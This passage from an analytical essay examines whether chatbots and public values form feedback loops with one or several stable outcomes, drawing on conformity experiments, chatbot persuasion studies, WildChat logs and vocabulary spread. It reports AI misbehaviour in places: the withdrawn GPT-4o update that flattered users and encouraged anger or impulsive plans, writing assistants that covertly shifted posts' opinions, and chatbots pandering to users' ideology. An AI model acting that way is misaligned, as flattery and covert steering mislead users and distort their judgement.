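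Van de Rijt also reanalysed earlier experiments and found the same kind of correction. In an artificial music market where researchers had swapped the download counts of popular and unpopular songs, the better song regained ground in all 20 pairs in which the swap had favoured the worse one. The response was steeper in an experiment by Goeree and colleagues. Each participant privately drew a ball from one of two urns and, after seeing everyone's earlier guesses, guessed which urn it came from. When 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of participants guessed wrong too, and when 64% were wrong, 57% did. The slope between those points is about 0.8, which is still too low to sustain an error. *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment* (2015) describes a simple theory of such copying, in which people ignore their own ball once one urn leads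 by more than two guesses. Real participants gave their own ball more weight than this theory predicts.

#### When people see only one option

The group with limited exposure produced a different result. Each newcomer saw only the options that two randomly drawn earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen A, the program recorded A for the newcomer as well. If c is the probability that someone who sees both options picks A, the urn function is

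G(x) = x² + 2x(1 − x)·c = x + (2c − 1)·x(1 − x)

A's share therefore rises whenever c is above one half. At the start, when A had 93% of the counts, only 13% of newcomers saw both options and could choose between them. On the elections and environmental questions, slightly more than half of those who could choose picked A, and its false lead became permanent. A's 54% on the elections question is barely distinguishable from an even split with about 550 participants, so that result could be due to chance. But the formula shows why exposure matters. Without counts, most people preferred B on both questions, so B would probably have won if it had started ahead. The loop would then have attractors at 0 and 1, even though people who see both options respond only moderately to popularity.

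Getting one answer from an AI model is more like the limited exposure than like a running count. A person who asks for advice and gets only a frank reply has not seen the tactful one and may never compare the two.

### The extra pull of being ahead

An average slope of 0.3 can conceal a much steeper response at one particular share. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, distinguish people's gradual response to popularity from an extra response to whichever option is ahead. Let d be A's disadvantage, meaning how much more often people choose B than A when the counts are level. Let M be the jump in the probability of choosing A as it moves from just behind to just ahead. When A is just ahead, the probability that the next person chooses it is

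½·(1 − d) + ½·M

This is above one half if M is greater than d. New choices then tend to extend A's majority, and Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that the majority has a positive probability of lasting forever.

Suppose 40% of people choose A when the counts are level, so that d is 0.2. With a jump of 0.3, people choose A 25% of the time when it is behind and 55% when it is ahead. If the size of the lead makes no further difference, 25% and 55% are both attractors. With a jump of 0.1, the figures are 35% and 45%. A cannot keep a majority when only 45% of newcomers choose it, so the loop has a single attractor at 35%.

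In the example with two stable outcomes, the gain is zero at both because the response changes only at 50%. A researcher who compared people's reactions to majorities of 70% and 90% would find no slope and might wrongly conclude that there was only one stable outcome. The jump at 50% also allows a small majority to last. With a smooth logistic curve and the same disadvantage, A can keep a majority only if the steepest slope is above about 1.5, and that majority is then at least 79%.

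Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the condition on three experiments, including van de Rijt's. They counted a question as showing lock-in if A finished with a majority in at least one run. This happened on 27 of the 28 questions where M was greater than d, and on 5 of the 29 where it was not. In theory the condition is sufficient but not necessary, though in these data it was also nearly necessary. Some of the runs had only 100 participants, so a few of the final majorities might have disappeared if the runs had continued.

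On five of van de Rijt's questions, the probability of choosing A rose by 7 to 23 percentage points between the ten-point bands of popularity just below and just above 50%. That corresponds to a local slope of 0.7 to 2.3, far above the average of 0.3. A still lost, because people happened to prefer B strongly on the questions with large jumps. According to Gelastopoulos and colleagues, lock-in would have been likely if the options had been equally appealing. As Franchini notes, the measured curves depend on the options and on what participants see, and no single curve fits all the experiments.

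#### Opinions that could belong to either party

Of the three experiments, the one by Macy and colleagues is the most relevant to values. Democrats and Republicans said whether they agreed with 20 statements on social issues, in eight separate groups of about 220 people. Before answering, participants learned which party's supporters had agreed more often in their group so far, but not by how much. On 19 of the 20 statements, the party whose supporters would have agreed less without this information agreed more in at least one group. The same opinion could therefore become typical of either party, depending on who answered early.

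The design made this more likely because people saw which party was ahead but not the exact counts. When people see exact counts, each choice against the majority visibly weakens the signal. Here the signal stayed equally strong until the other party took the lead. The experiment also recorded what people said while they could see which party was ahead, and their private views may have changed less.

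A model that always gives the majority's answer can produce the same jump even if people respond smoothly. This is why the model in an earlier example created two attractors on closely divided questions, even though it could move public opinion by at most ten percentage points.

### How many people decide for themselves

People who already know their answer anchor a group. *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment* (Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi, 2011) measured how many such people a group needs. In the larger of its two experiments, 104 Japanese students in two groups answered 120 general-knowledge questions with two options each. They answered one after another, first without seeing others' answers and then with increasingly complete counts of the earlier answers.

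The researchers assumed that a student either knew the answer or guessed, so if 60% were right on their own, 20% knew it and 80% were guessing. They then estimated how the students who did not know responded to a share z of earlier answers:

h(z) = ½·[1 + 0.761·tanh(3.80·(z − ½))]

Near an even split, the slope is about 1.45, so these students exaggerated small majorities. But the curve flattens as the majority grows, and even after a unanimous count they would choose the other answer 14% of the time.

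If p is the fraction of people who do not know the answer, the urn function is 1 − p + p·h(z), because everyone who knows chooses correctly. The loop has one attractor when p is 0.8, at 87% correct, and two when p is 0.95, at 83% and 27%. Mori and colleagues put the threshold between one attractor and two at p = 0.934, so the wrong outcome disappears once about 7% of people know the answer.

The evidence for the threshold comes mainly from simulation. Of 43 runs on the hardest questions, which students who saw no counts got right about half the time, 16 ended with a majority for the wrong answer. None of the 46 runs on the easiest questions did. But after about 50 people, a slow correction looks much like a second attractor, so the researchers used the fitted curve to simulate what would happen with a million. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends heavily on this step.

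For values the threshold could be much lower, because people who make up their own minds do not all choose the same side. If they divide evenly, they no longer favour one outcome, and two attractors appear as soon as p × 1.45 is above 1, or when about 69% of people copy. Mori and Hisakado (2015), in *Correlation function for generalized Pólya urns*, give a formula for the extreme case in which copiers always follow the majority. If a share q of independent people favour A, with q above one half, there are two attractors when the fraction of copiers is above

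1 − 1/(2q)

The threshold is 50% if the independent people all agree, but 17% if they split 60 to 40. (The condition M > d gives the same result, with p as the jump and (1 − p)(2q − 1) as B's disadvantage.) A society may therefore need more independent people on questions that divide them closely than on questions where they agree.

The curve may not apply to values. Someone who does not know which composer wrote a symphony has a good reason to copy, especially when correct answers earn money. Someone who prefers frankness to tact does not have that reason, but may still copy to fit in.

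### Majorities on moral questions

People sometimes react against the majority's moral judgment. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) examines a forum where readers decide who is at fault in a story and the majority verdict appears after 18 hours. After it appeared, newcomers gave the same verdict more often than people had just before if it concerned only the main character, but less often if it concerned several characters. This was not a randomized experiment, and people who join a discussion late may differ from those who join early. Still, the uptake response could rise for one moral verdict and fall for another.

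People can also respond differently to positive and negative influence. The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias* describes a randomized experiment on a social news site. A fake positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average, while users corrected fake negative ratings. The effect also varied with the topic. Mori and colleagues assumed that copiers respond equally to a lead for either answer. That assumption would be risky for values if people join in praise more readily than in criticism.

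### One conversation with a chatbot

A chatbot's arguments may persuade people more or less than a count of other people's choices. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues measured how people and a chatbot influenced each other. They assigned each of 266 US adults one of 50 controversial topics. Some participants debated the topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which argued against their initial opinion. Others debated a version that was also given their background, general opinions and reasons for their view. A control group read a fixed opposing statement and could search the web.

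On a five-point scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points in the control group, 0.87 with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalized one. After adjustment for topic, conversation with the standard chatbot added 0.12 points (standard error 0.17) and conversation with the personalized one added 0.18 (standard error 0.19), but neither effect is distinguishable from zero.

People began an average of 3.46 points away from the standard chatbot, so the conversation added about 0.12/3.46, or 0.035 of a point, for each point of distance. The standard error is 0.05, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.13. This is a rough estimate of one part of the uptake response, for two reasons:

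- The control group also read an opposing argument. The comparison therefore measures what conversation adds to reading, and leaves out whatever effect the reading had.
- Jiang and colleagues recorded the size of each change but not its direction. If every change had been towards the chatbot, the slope would have been 0.87/3.46, or 0.25. Some of the changes were probably random or in the opposite direction, so the true figure should be lower.

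The average also includes a few large changes. In six of 82 conversations with the personalized chatbot, the person and the chatbot had swapped positions by the end, mainly because the person moved. This happened in one of 84 conversations with the standard chatbot. These numbers are too small for a firm comparison, but if most people keep their positions and a few switch sides, an average slope is a poor description of how nearly all of them respond.

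The chatbots moved much further than the people. The standard chatbot ended 1.2 points closer to neutral or to the participant's side, about a third of the initial distance, and the personalized one moved almost 1.5 points. The conversation therefore contains a small feedback loop, in which the model adapts within minutes and without retraining. This adaptation also weakens the lean that the person is exposed to, so the slope might be higher for a chatbot that held its position.

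Even a small uptake response could matter if training exaggerates majorities. The steepest retraining response estimated earlier, from a model trained with a very weak penalty, was about 4. Multiplying this by an uptake of 0.035 gives a loop gain of 0.14. The gain is about 0.5 at the upper end of the interval, and reaches 1 only if every recorded change was towards the chatbot. These figures are based on one conversation per round of the loop, although people may have hundreds of conversations before the next model appears.

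### From one conversation to a lasting change

The effect of repeated conversations depends on how much of each change survives until the next one. Suppose every conversation closes a fraction k of the remaining distance between a person and the model, and a fraction r of the accumulated change then fades. Just before each new conversation, the total change settles at this fraction of the original distance:

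(1 − r)·k / [1 − (1 − r)(1 − k)]

With k = 0.035, the results are:

| Change that fades between conversations | Long-run share of the distance closed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 1% | 78% |
| None | 100% |

The same ten-minute effect can therefore mean almost no influence or almost complete adoption. Of the two experiments in the introduction, one produced a lasting shift and the other a brief one. A study with one conversation and one survey cannot show which kind of shift occurred.

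The formula also assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first. People might get used to a chatbot's arguments, or they might come to trust it more. Either would change k over time.

### When AI edits what people write

People can pass on a model's bias without changing their minds. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, cite experiments in which writing assistants with a built-in opinion shifted what people expressed without their noticing. In their own tests, they asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics and told them to preserve the writer's meaning. Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable to the topic in every case except atheism, and most of the other models behaved similarly.

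The opinions that models stated did not reliably predict the direction of their edits, with a correlation of only 0.41. On atheism, models stated favourable opinions but edited posts in the opposite direction. An experiment on uptake would therefore have to measure a model's lean in the task that people use it for.

Small edits can add up when people read one another's posts. In the model that Tsirtsis and colleagues build on the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, each person combines a fixed opinion with the edited opinions of others. Suppose everyone's fixed opinion is 0.5 and has a weight of 0.2. The AI keeps 90% of what a writer thinks and replaces the rest with an opinion of 0.8. The average opinion then settles where

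x = 0.2·0.5 + 0.8·(0.9·x + 0.1·0.8)

which gives x = 0.586. A single edit moves a neutral post by three percentage points, but the public moves by almost nine. The gain is 0.72, so this loop has one attractor and the AI's lean determines where it is. The numbers are invented, and they assume that every post goes through the AI and that writers accept all the edits.

Edited text can also reach the next model directly. If a developer trains a model on posts that an assistant has made more favourable to A, the model learns from posts that overstate public support for A. This does not require persuading anyone, and the change cannot fade from memory because it is in the text.

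### Measuring the whole response

To estimate the uptake response, researchers would need to give different groups assistants with different leans. Comparing one lean with a control gives only the average slope between two points, which can come from a straight line or a jump. The groups would also have to use the assistants repeatedly over weeks or months, so that changes have time to accumulate or fade.

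Measuring the slope precisely near an even split takes many participants. Suppose researchers compare assistants with leans of 30% and 70% on a question that divides people evenly. With about 1,250 people in each group, the standard error of the slope is 0.05. To measure the slope between leans of 45% and 55% equally well, they would need about 20,000 in each group, because the difference between the leans is a quarter as large. Asking people before and after the experiment would reduce these numbers. Researchers could also start with closely divided questions, where a jump has the best chance of exceeding an option's disadvantage.

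Participants would also need to influence one another, as they did in the experiments with counts. If each person talked to an assistant alone, the study would not measure the effects of friends repeating what they have read. Researchers could instead form many separate communities, give each its own assistant, and retrain that assistant on the community's choices. Some communities would start with a majority for A and others with a majority for B.

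Mori and Hisakado provide a way to analyse such data by comparing later choices in communities where the first choice was A with those in communities where it was B. The difference eventually disappears if the loop has one attractor, but some of it remains if the loop has two. The part that disappears fades at about the rate given earlier for affine urns, so after 100 choices roughly 4% of it remains if the slope at the attractor is 0.3, but 63% if the slope is 0.9.

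### What makes the response steeper or flatter

Conformity steepens the response most clearly where people can see which side is ahead, and the quiz experiments show that the effect is largest when people have little information of their own. Private experience makes the response less steep. Goeree's participants earned money for correct guesses and would have done better to follow the others more, but they still gave considerable weight to a single ball they had seen privately. Someone who has lost a friend through a tactless remark has much stronger evidence about frankness than that ball gave the participants. In the conversations that Jiang and colleagues recorded, changes of position by either the person or the chatbot were especially likely to follow a personal story from the participant.

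Resistance to influence probably varies widely between values. Jiang and colleagues cite decades of research in which weakly held attitudes shifted fairly easily, while moral beliefs and those tied to a person's identity were much harder to change. So the average shift across 50 mixed topics could be too low for topics like how formal a chatbot should be and too high for topics like abortion. This fits the earlier calculation in which a model kept people's preference on frankness but drifted to one extreme or the other on formality.

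When people use the same model, their individual changes add up. If 1,000 people each shift by three percentage points, independently and in random directions, their average typically moves by about a tenth of a point. If one model shifts them all in the same direction, the average moves by the full three points. Personalization can weaken this effect. A chatbot that moves a third of the way towards each user gives people on opposite sides different answers, so their views converge less and stay closer to where they started.

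If people trust a model less and give it half the weight, the slope of their response halves. If they know that a model always favours A by 20 points and subtract that amount, the slope stays the same, because a further one-point increase still moves them as much as before. Discounting a constant bias therefore changes where the outcomes are, and possibly how many there are. People have to notice a bias before they can discount it. Jiang's participants underestimated how far the chatbot had moved towards them, and they rated the personalized version as no more flattering than the standard one, although it had moved further.

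## Observations of deployed systems

An experiment can give separate groups different assistants, but the public has only one history, which nobody can rerun. Records of ordinary use, however, cover the months of repeated conversations that experiments leave out. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that conversation logs are much more realistic than laboratory studies. But nobody designed the logs to separate cause from effect, and companies own most of them.

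### Diversity in messages to ChatGPT

WildChat is a public log of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over one year. Qiu and colleagues searched it for signs of the feedback loop. They removed 97,809 conversations, most of which looked like automated use of the site. They used language models to list the concepts in each conversation, then arranged 5.4 million of these in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad clusters near the root. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

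Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on how closely related two randomly drawn concepts are:

D = 1 − log(average of N/n) / log N

N is the number of concepts in the tree, and n is the number in the smallest cluster that contains both members of a pair. The score is 1 if all pairs are unrelated and 0 if people only mention one concept. In a tree of a million concepts, the score is 0.5 if the smallest cluster containing each pair has 1,000 concepts.

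Because the formula takes the average before the logarithm, a few repeated concepts count heavily. Suppose one concept makes up 3% of all mentions in that tree and everything else is unrelated. Two mentions drawn at random will both be that concept about once in 1,100 tries, which is enough to lower the score from 1 to 0.51. A single big news story could reduce the score even if people's other interests stayed just as varied.

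Qiu and colleagues expected diversity to turn downward whenever the website switched to a new version of GPT trained on newer human data. They tested this with a regression kink design, fitting one curve to the data before each switch and another to the data after it, then checking whether the slope changed abruptly at the switch. The method assumes that other influences, such as people's growing familiarity with chatbots, change too gradually to produce a kink.

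On the main measure, diversity turned downward at two updates of GPT-3.5 Turbo and one of GPT-4, the only three switches with enough data. Five other combinations of measure and data gave broadly similar results for the first GPT-3.5 update. They were less consistent for the second, where a measure of how evenly messages spread over broad topics turned upward (p = 0.06).

Over the whole year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The diversity of all concepts fell for both. The researchers suggest that some of the increases came from people finding more uses for a versatile tool.

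A further analysis followed the 1% of people who used the site most and controlled for the individual user, date, language and other factors. Each additional version update was associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant on only two, and p was 0.07 on the main measure. The effects were also small. One update was associated with a drop of 0.106 in the measure of topic spread, about a seventh of the residual standard deviation.

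### Other explanations for the drops

A version switch changes many things at once. If the new version refuses more requests or handles long documents better, people may ask for different things the next day without any change in their values. The switch would then have caused the kink, but the kink would not be evidence that training on users' data was responsible. Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred.

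The users may also have changed. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) cites estimates that 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used conversational AI by 2024 and that a tenth of the world's population used ChatGPT by July 2025. When use grows this fast, people who use a website in its first month may differ a lot from those who arrive later. Following the same people over time reduces this problem, but the main measure then uses data from only 181 heavy users. Among light users, diversity rose with use, possibly because those who found the chatbot unhelpful had left.

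People could also have moved some tasks from one model to the other, which would lower diversity for GPT-4 and raise it for GPT-3.5 even if nobody's interests changed. Qiu and colleagues consider this a partial explanation at best, since it doesn't account for the large difference on value-laden concepts.

Lineage diversity measures which concepts people mention, but often not which side they take, and this is its most important limitation for determining the number of outcomes. Someone who wants to ban abortion and someone who wants to protect it may both contribute the concept "abortion". The public share, x, could therefore move from 50% to 90% without changing lineage diversity.

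Even a direct measure of disagreement would not show whether there is one stable outcome or several. If a share x of the public favours A, the chance that two random people disagree is 2x(1 − x). Suppose a public starts evenly split and ends with 80% favouring A, so that this chance falls from 50% to 32%. The fall is the same whether 80% is the only attractor or there is another at 20% that the public did not reach. Rising disagreement would not distinguish the cases either, because a public that starts with 5% favouring A and moves to a single attractor at 50% becomes more divided. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to observe publics that started on different sides, or a public before, during and after a temporary influence.

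### Words that spread from models to people

Vocabulary is the easiest kind of uptake to observe, because models overuse certain words and archives show how often people used them before. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found that the share of journal articles from the publisher MDPI containing "underscores" rose from 0.8% in 2021 to 22.8% in 2025. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) compared news writing from 2020–21 with that from 2023–24, using the 20 words that GPT-4.1-mini overused most in each language. The frequency of these words rose by 15.1% on average, while that of comparison words fell by 4.5%. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, including a drop of 33% in Persian. Juzek could not control for changes in which news sites the archive covered, and he treats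 the link to AI as a correlation.

A text may contain a model's words, though, without the writer having adopted them. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) examined the petition site Change.org, which introduced an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. The researchers estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions in the countries with the tool. Compared with Australia, petitions there became 23% more similar to one another and typically about 54 words longer, but they were no more likely to attract a comment or ten signatures. The staggered launch makes this strong evidence that the tool changed the texts, but the study doesn't show whether the petitioners wanted anything different. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarizes an analysis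 of more than 880,000 texts in which AI tools made writing styles more alike but left the overall meaning largely unchanged.

Speech is better evidence than writing that people have adopted a model's words, because they cannot paste its output into a live conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes, using software to select unscripted ones. For each word that ChatGPT favoured, they used other words with a similar history to estimate how often people would have said it without ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It was 9% above the estimate in a general sample and 7% below it in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common,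 13 of them clearly so.

"Underscore" became less common in the podcasts, even though its use in journal articles had risen sharply. Word frequencies in writing can therefore greatly overstate how much people's own vocabulary has changed. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also examined unscripted speech and found a moderate, selective shift towards words that AI favours, but no significant rise in "delve".

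Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language is no longer independent of the models that train on it. This is reasonable for vocabulary, although only a small part of it is affected. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) counts slightly over a thousand affected words in scientific papers. Values may spread less easily than words, because people usually notice when an argument goes against their moral views. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, only 3% of participants noticed that a chatbot was steering their choice of words.

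#### Opinions

There is much less field evidence on opinions. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compares political comments before and after ChatGPT's release with those of a comparison group. Relative to that group, liberal-leaning authors became more liberal and conservative-leaning authors more conservative. But the published coefficients imply that these authors' average positions moved by at most 0.0003 on the paper's scale. Nearly all of the difference comes from the comparison group, which drifted towards the centre by between 0.002 and 0.008. The result therefore depends on assuming that, without ChatGPT, the authors outside the comparison group would have drifted in the same way.

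The number of people who discuss a subject with chatbots limits how far chatbots can directly move average public opinion. In a survey of 2,499 people in the UK, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information in the week before the 2024 election. If each of them had moved three points in the same direction, the average across the electorate would have moved by 0.4 of a point. This effect could still grow as more people use chatbots or repeat what they learned from them.

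### Reversals as tests of hysteresis

One way to test for hysteresis is to see whether people's values return to what they were once the influence that changed them is gone. Developers often withdraw and change models, so there should be many chances to run this test, but hardly anyone has measured people's values before and after such changes.

The word "delve" comes closest to a complete test. Its use in podcasts peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below its estimated level without ChatGPT in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. Later OpenAI models use the word much less, so the models' original push towards it had weakened. "Delve" also rose and fell in scientific writing. Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that its use there began to drop soon after people publicly identified it as a ChatGPT word in early 2024, while "significant",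 which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) shows that this rise and fall was far more common among style words in 2022–2025 than in any of the eight preceding three-year periods it examined.

The decline of "delve" looks like a return to a single attractor, except that its use in speech fell below the old level. Removing a push would not do that by itself. People had started to avoid the word because it sounded like AI, which was a push in the opposite direction. In the earlier hysteresis calculation, a strong enough opposite push restored the old majority, so "delve" might also have declined in a system with two attractors. The decline does show that widespread uptake can reverse within two years.

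"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common in podcasts. This would suggest hysteresis if newer models no longer favoured those words, but if they still do, they are still encouraging people to use them. The best test would be a word that models stopped favouring and that nobody ridiculed.

WildChat has no GPT-4 conversations between July and November 2023, a gap that Qiu and colleagues describe as an outage on the site. They did not set out to study the gap, but it provides another possible test. Their analysis of heavy users includes a term for the period after it. Value-laden concepts were more diverse in that period on two of four measures (p = 0.003 and p = 0.034), with no clear difference on the other two. This could mean that people's interests broadened again while they were away from GPT-4. However, they could still use GPT-3.5 on the site or GPT-4 elsewhere, and GPT-4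 probably returned in a newer version.

#### The flattering version of GPT-4o

The best-known withdrawal is of an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that standard tests of the model looked good before the release and that a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

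Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns show what people like in a chatbot, but not whether a week of flattery makes someone more confident in a grievance or less tolerant of frank friends. OpenAI's account mentions no measurement of users' values at any stage. The model recovered because the company restored the old version, which would have happened whether the feedback had one stable outcome or several. It is unknown whether the users changed or, if they did, whether they recovered.

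The episode was also too short to be a good test. The update lasted less than one round of retraining, and a brief push can fail to dislodge a majority even when there are two attractors, as an earlier example showed. Individual users could still have changed, as they did in Teng and colleagues' experiment with a deliberately persuasive chatbot.

OpenAI already tries out updates on a small number of users, so it is well placed to run a proper test. It could give an update to a randomly chosen group, ask them and a comparison group about their values, withdraw the update, and ask both groups again months later. This would measure how long changes in individuals' values last, but not how the whole feedback loop responds.

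### What OpenAI discloses about retraining

The same account describes the retraining response in more detail than most company documents do. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals in reinforcement learning, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI then considered users' reactions when deciding whether to release the updated model. A company that uses approval in both training and release decisions selects for it twice. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would put less emphasis on immediate reactions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced that the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which the model can also influence.

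New models start partly from earlier ones. OpenAI describes starting from a pre-trained base model, fine-tuning it on ideal responses written by "humans or existing models", and then applying reinforcement learning. The base model can act as a fixed reference for as long as the company keeps it. Responses from existing models work more like a moving reference and can carry one generation's lean into the next. OpenAI does not say what proportion of the responses came from models. The proportion matters because, as calculated earlier, the more the reference moves, the weaker people's uptake must be to guarantee a single outcome. OpenAI also does not say there how much of the base model's training text came from AI, so outsiders cannot calculate how quickly an early lean would fade.

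Some earlier examples assumed yearly releases, but OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. At that rate, the very weak anchor that took 69 rounds to halve the distance would do so in about 14 years instead of 69. But an update counts as a full round only if it includes new evidence of what people value, and some updates may only change how the company combines existing signals.

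Some updates also go unannounced. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not proactively announce it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for asking many models the same questions daily or weekly to detect undisclosed changes. These records would give researchers reliable dates of model changes for tests like the one on WildChat, and would show how closely a model's lean follows public opinion.

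### Written values as anchors

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when users were giving the April update good ratings. The company placed its own judgement above those ratings when it withdrew the update. A written document can therefore act as an anchor if the company enforces it and doesn't revise it to match users' current preferences.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the Model Spec has changed substantially since the first version in 2024, partly in response to user preferences and public feedback. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that an earlier revision used feedback on the first version and lessons from real-world use, alongside pilot studies with around 1,000 people. The survey described in the introduction later led to further changes. Public opinion can therefore influence the document, and if chatbots have influenced that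 opinion, the document is partly inside the feedback loop.

In the earlier calculation with a moving tradition, the public always ended at 50%, the position of the developer's fixed data set. Now let a document take the place of the data set, and let the developer revise it a tenth of the way towards current opinion every round, just as the tradition moves:

x' = 0.7·h + 0.3·m

m = 0.2·d + 0.8·x

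h' = 0.9·h + 0.1·x

d' = 0.9·d + 0.1·x

Here h is the tradition and d is the document's position. Nothing in the loop is fixed any longer, so this is the neutral case, and the revisions remove the pull towards 50%. If the document starts at 50% and the public's opinion has already settled between the document and the tradition, the public stays at 59% if the tradition starts at 60% and at 41% if it starts at 40%.

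OpenAI does not adopt every change the public suggests, so its own judgement remains an influence. That judgement may shift with public opinion, because the people who revise the document use chatbots and read the same news as everyone else. The less it shifts, the better it anchors the feedback loop. A rule that the company refuses to change for any level of public support would be a much firmer anchor than a default about tone. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a comparable document, which it calls a constitution, and there too only the parts that stay fixed when users' opinions change can anchor the loop.

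Revising a document after public input makes it more legitimate and gives the developer a chance to correct mistakes. The developer could keep some of the anchoring effect by comparing new survey answers with those from before chatbots, or by giving extra weight to answers from people who rarely use chatbots.

### Whether rival chatbots lean the same way

Asking a second chatbot is a useful check on the first only if the two lean differently. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 people in the US discussed policy questions with different models. The models did not differ significantly on any of the 12 topics in how they changed people's beliefs. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues used to edit posts also mostly leaned the same way. Models' styles are less uniform. Juzek found that GPT's word preferences had a correlation of 0.85 with Claude Haiku's, but only 0.46 with those of Google's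 Gemini.

Political leanings vary somewhat more. The journalist John Burn-Murdoch had chatbots discuss 61 topics with simulated users, and Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* reports that the two chatbots moved users in opposite directions. All the major chatbots nevertheless moved people away from the most extreme positions, according to the passage reprinted in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. The simulations of Qiu and colleagues showed the opposite, a move to extremes. If real users respond as the simulated ones did, this moderating effect would work against attractors near unanimity and could make a single moderate outcome more likely, whichever company's chatbot people use.

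A political lean shared by chatbots is compatible with one stable outcome or several, depending on whether the lean changes as the public's values change. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that all except Grok had changed little in response to the shift in Washington politics. This is weak evidence that chatbots' political leanings respond little to events, which would keep the loop gain low. But a change of government is a poor proxy for a change in public values, because a swing of a few percentage points can decide an election.

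Chatbots may also present different views to different people. *AI Pandering* (2026) examines whether ChatGPT and Grok adapt their political answers to the user's ideology, as inferred from the conversation. If they do, a model's average political lean is a poor guide to what any one user reads, and the same chatbot could confirm the opinions of two people with opposite views.

Brookings also reports that newer, openly political chatbots are dividing the market. If people choose a chatbot that shares their politics, society could split without any loop having two attractors. Suppose two groups have the same evenly split tradition and give it a weight of 0.7, but use chatbots with different fixed leans, 70% towards A for the first group and 30% for the second. The first group settles at 56% and the second at 44%, from any starting point. If the groups swapped chatbots, their opinions would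 swap too, so the difference comes from the chatbots, although an observer might mistake the two outcomes for two attractors of one loop.
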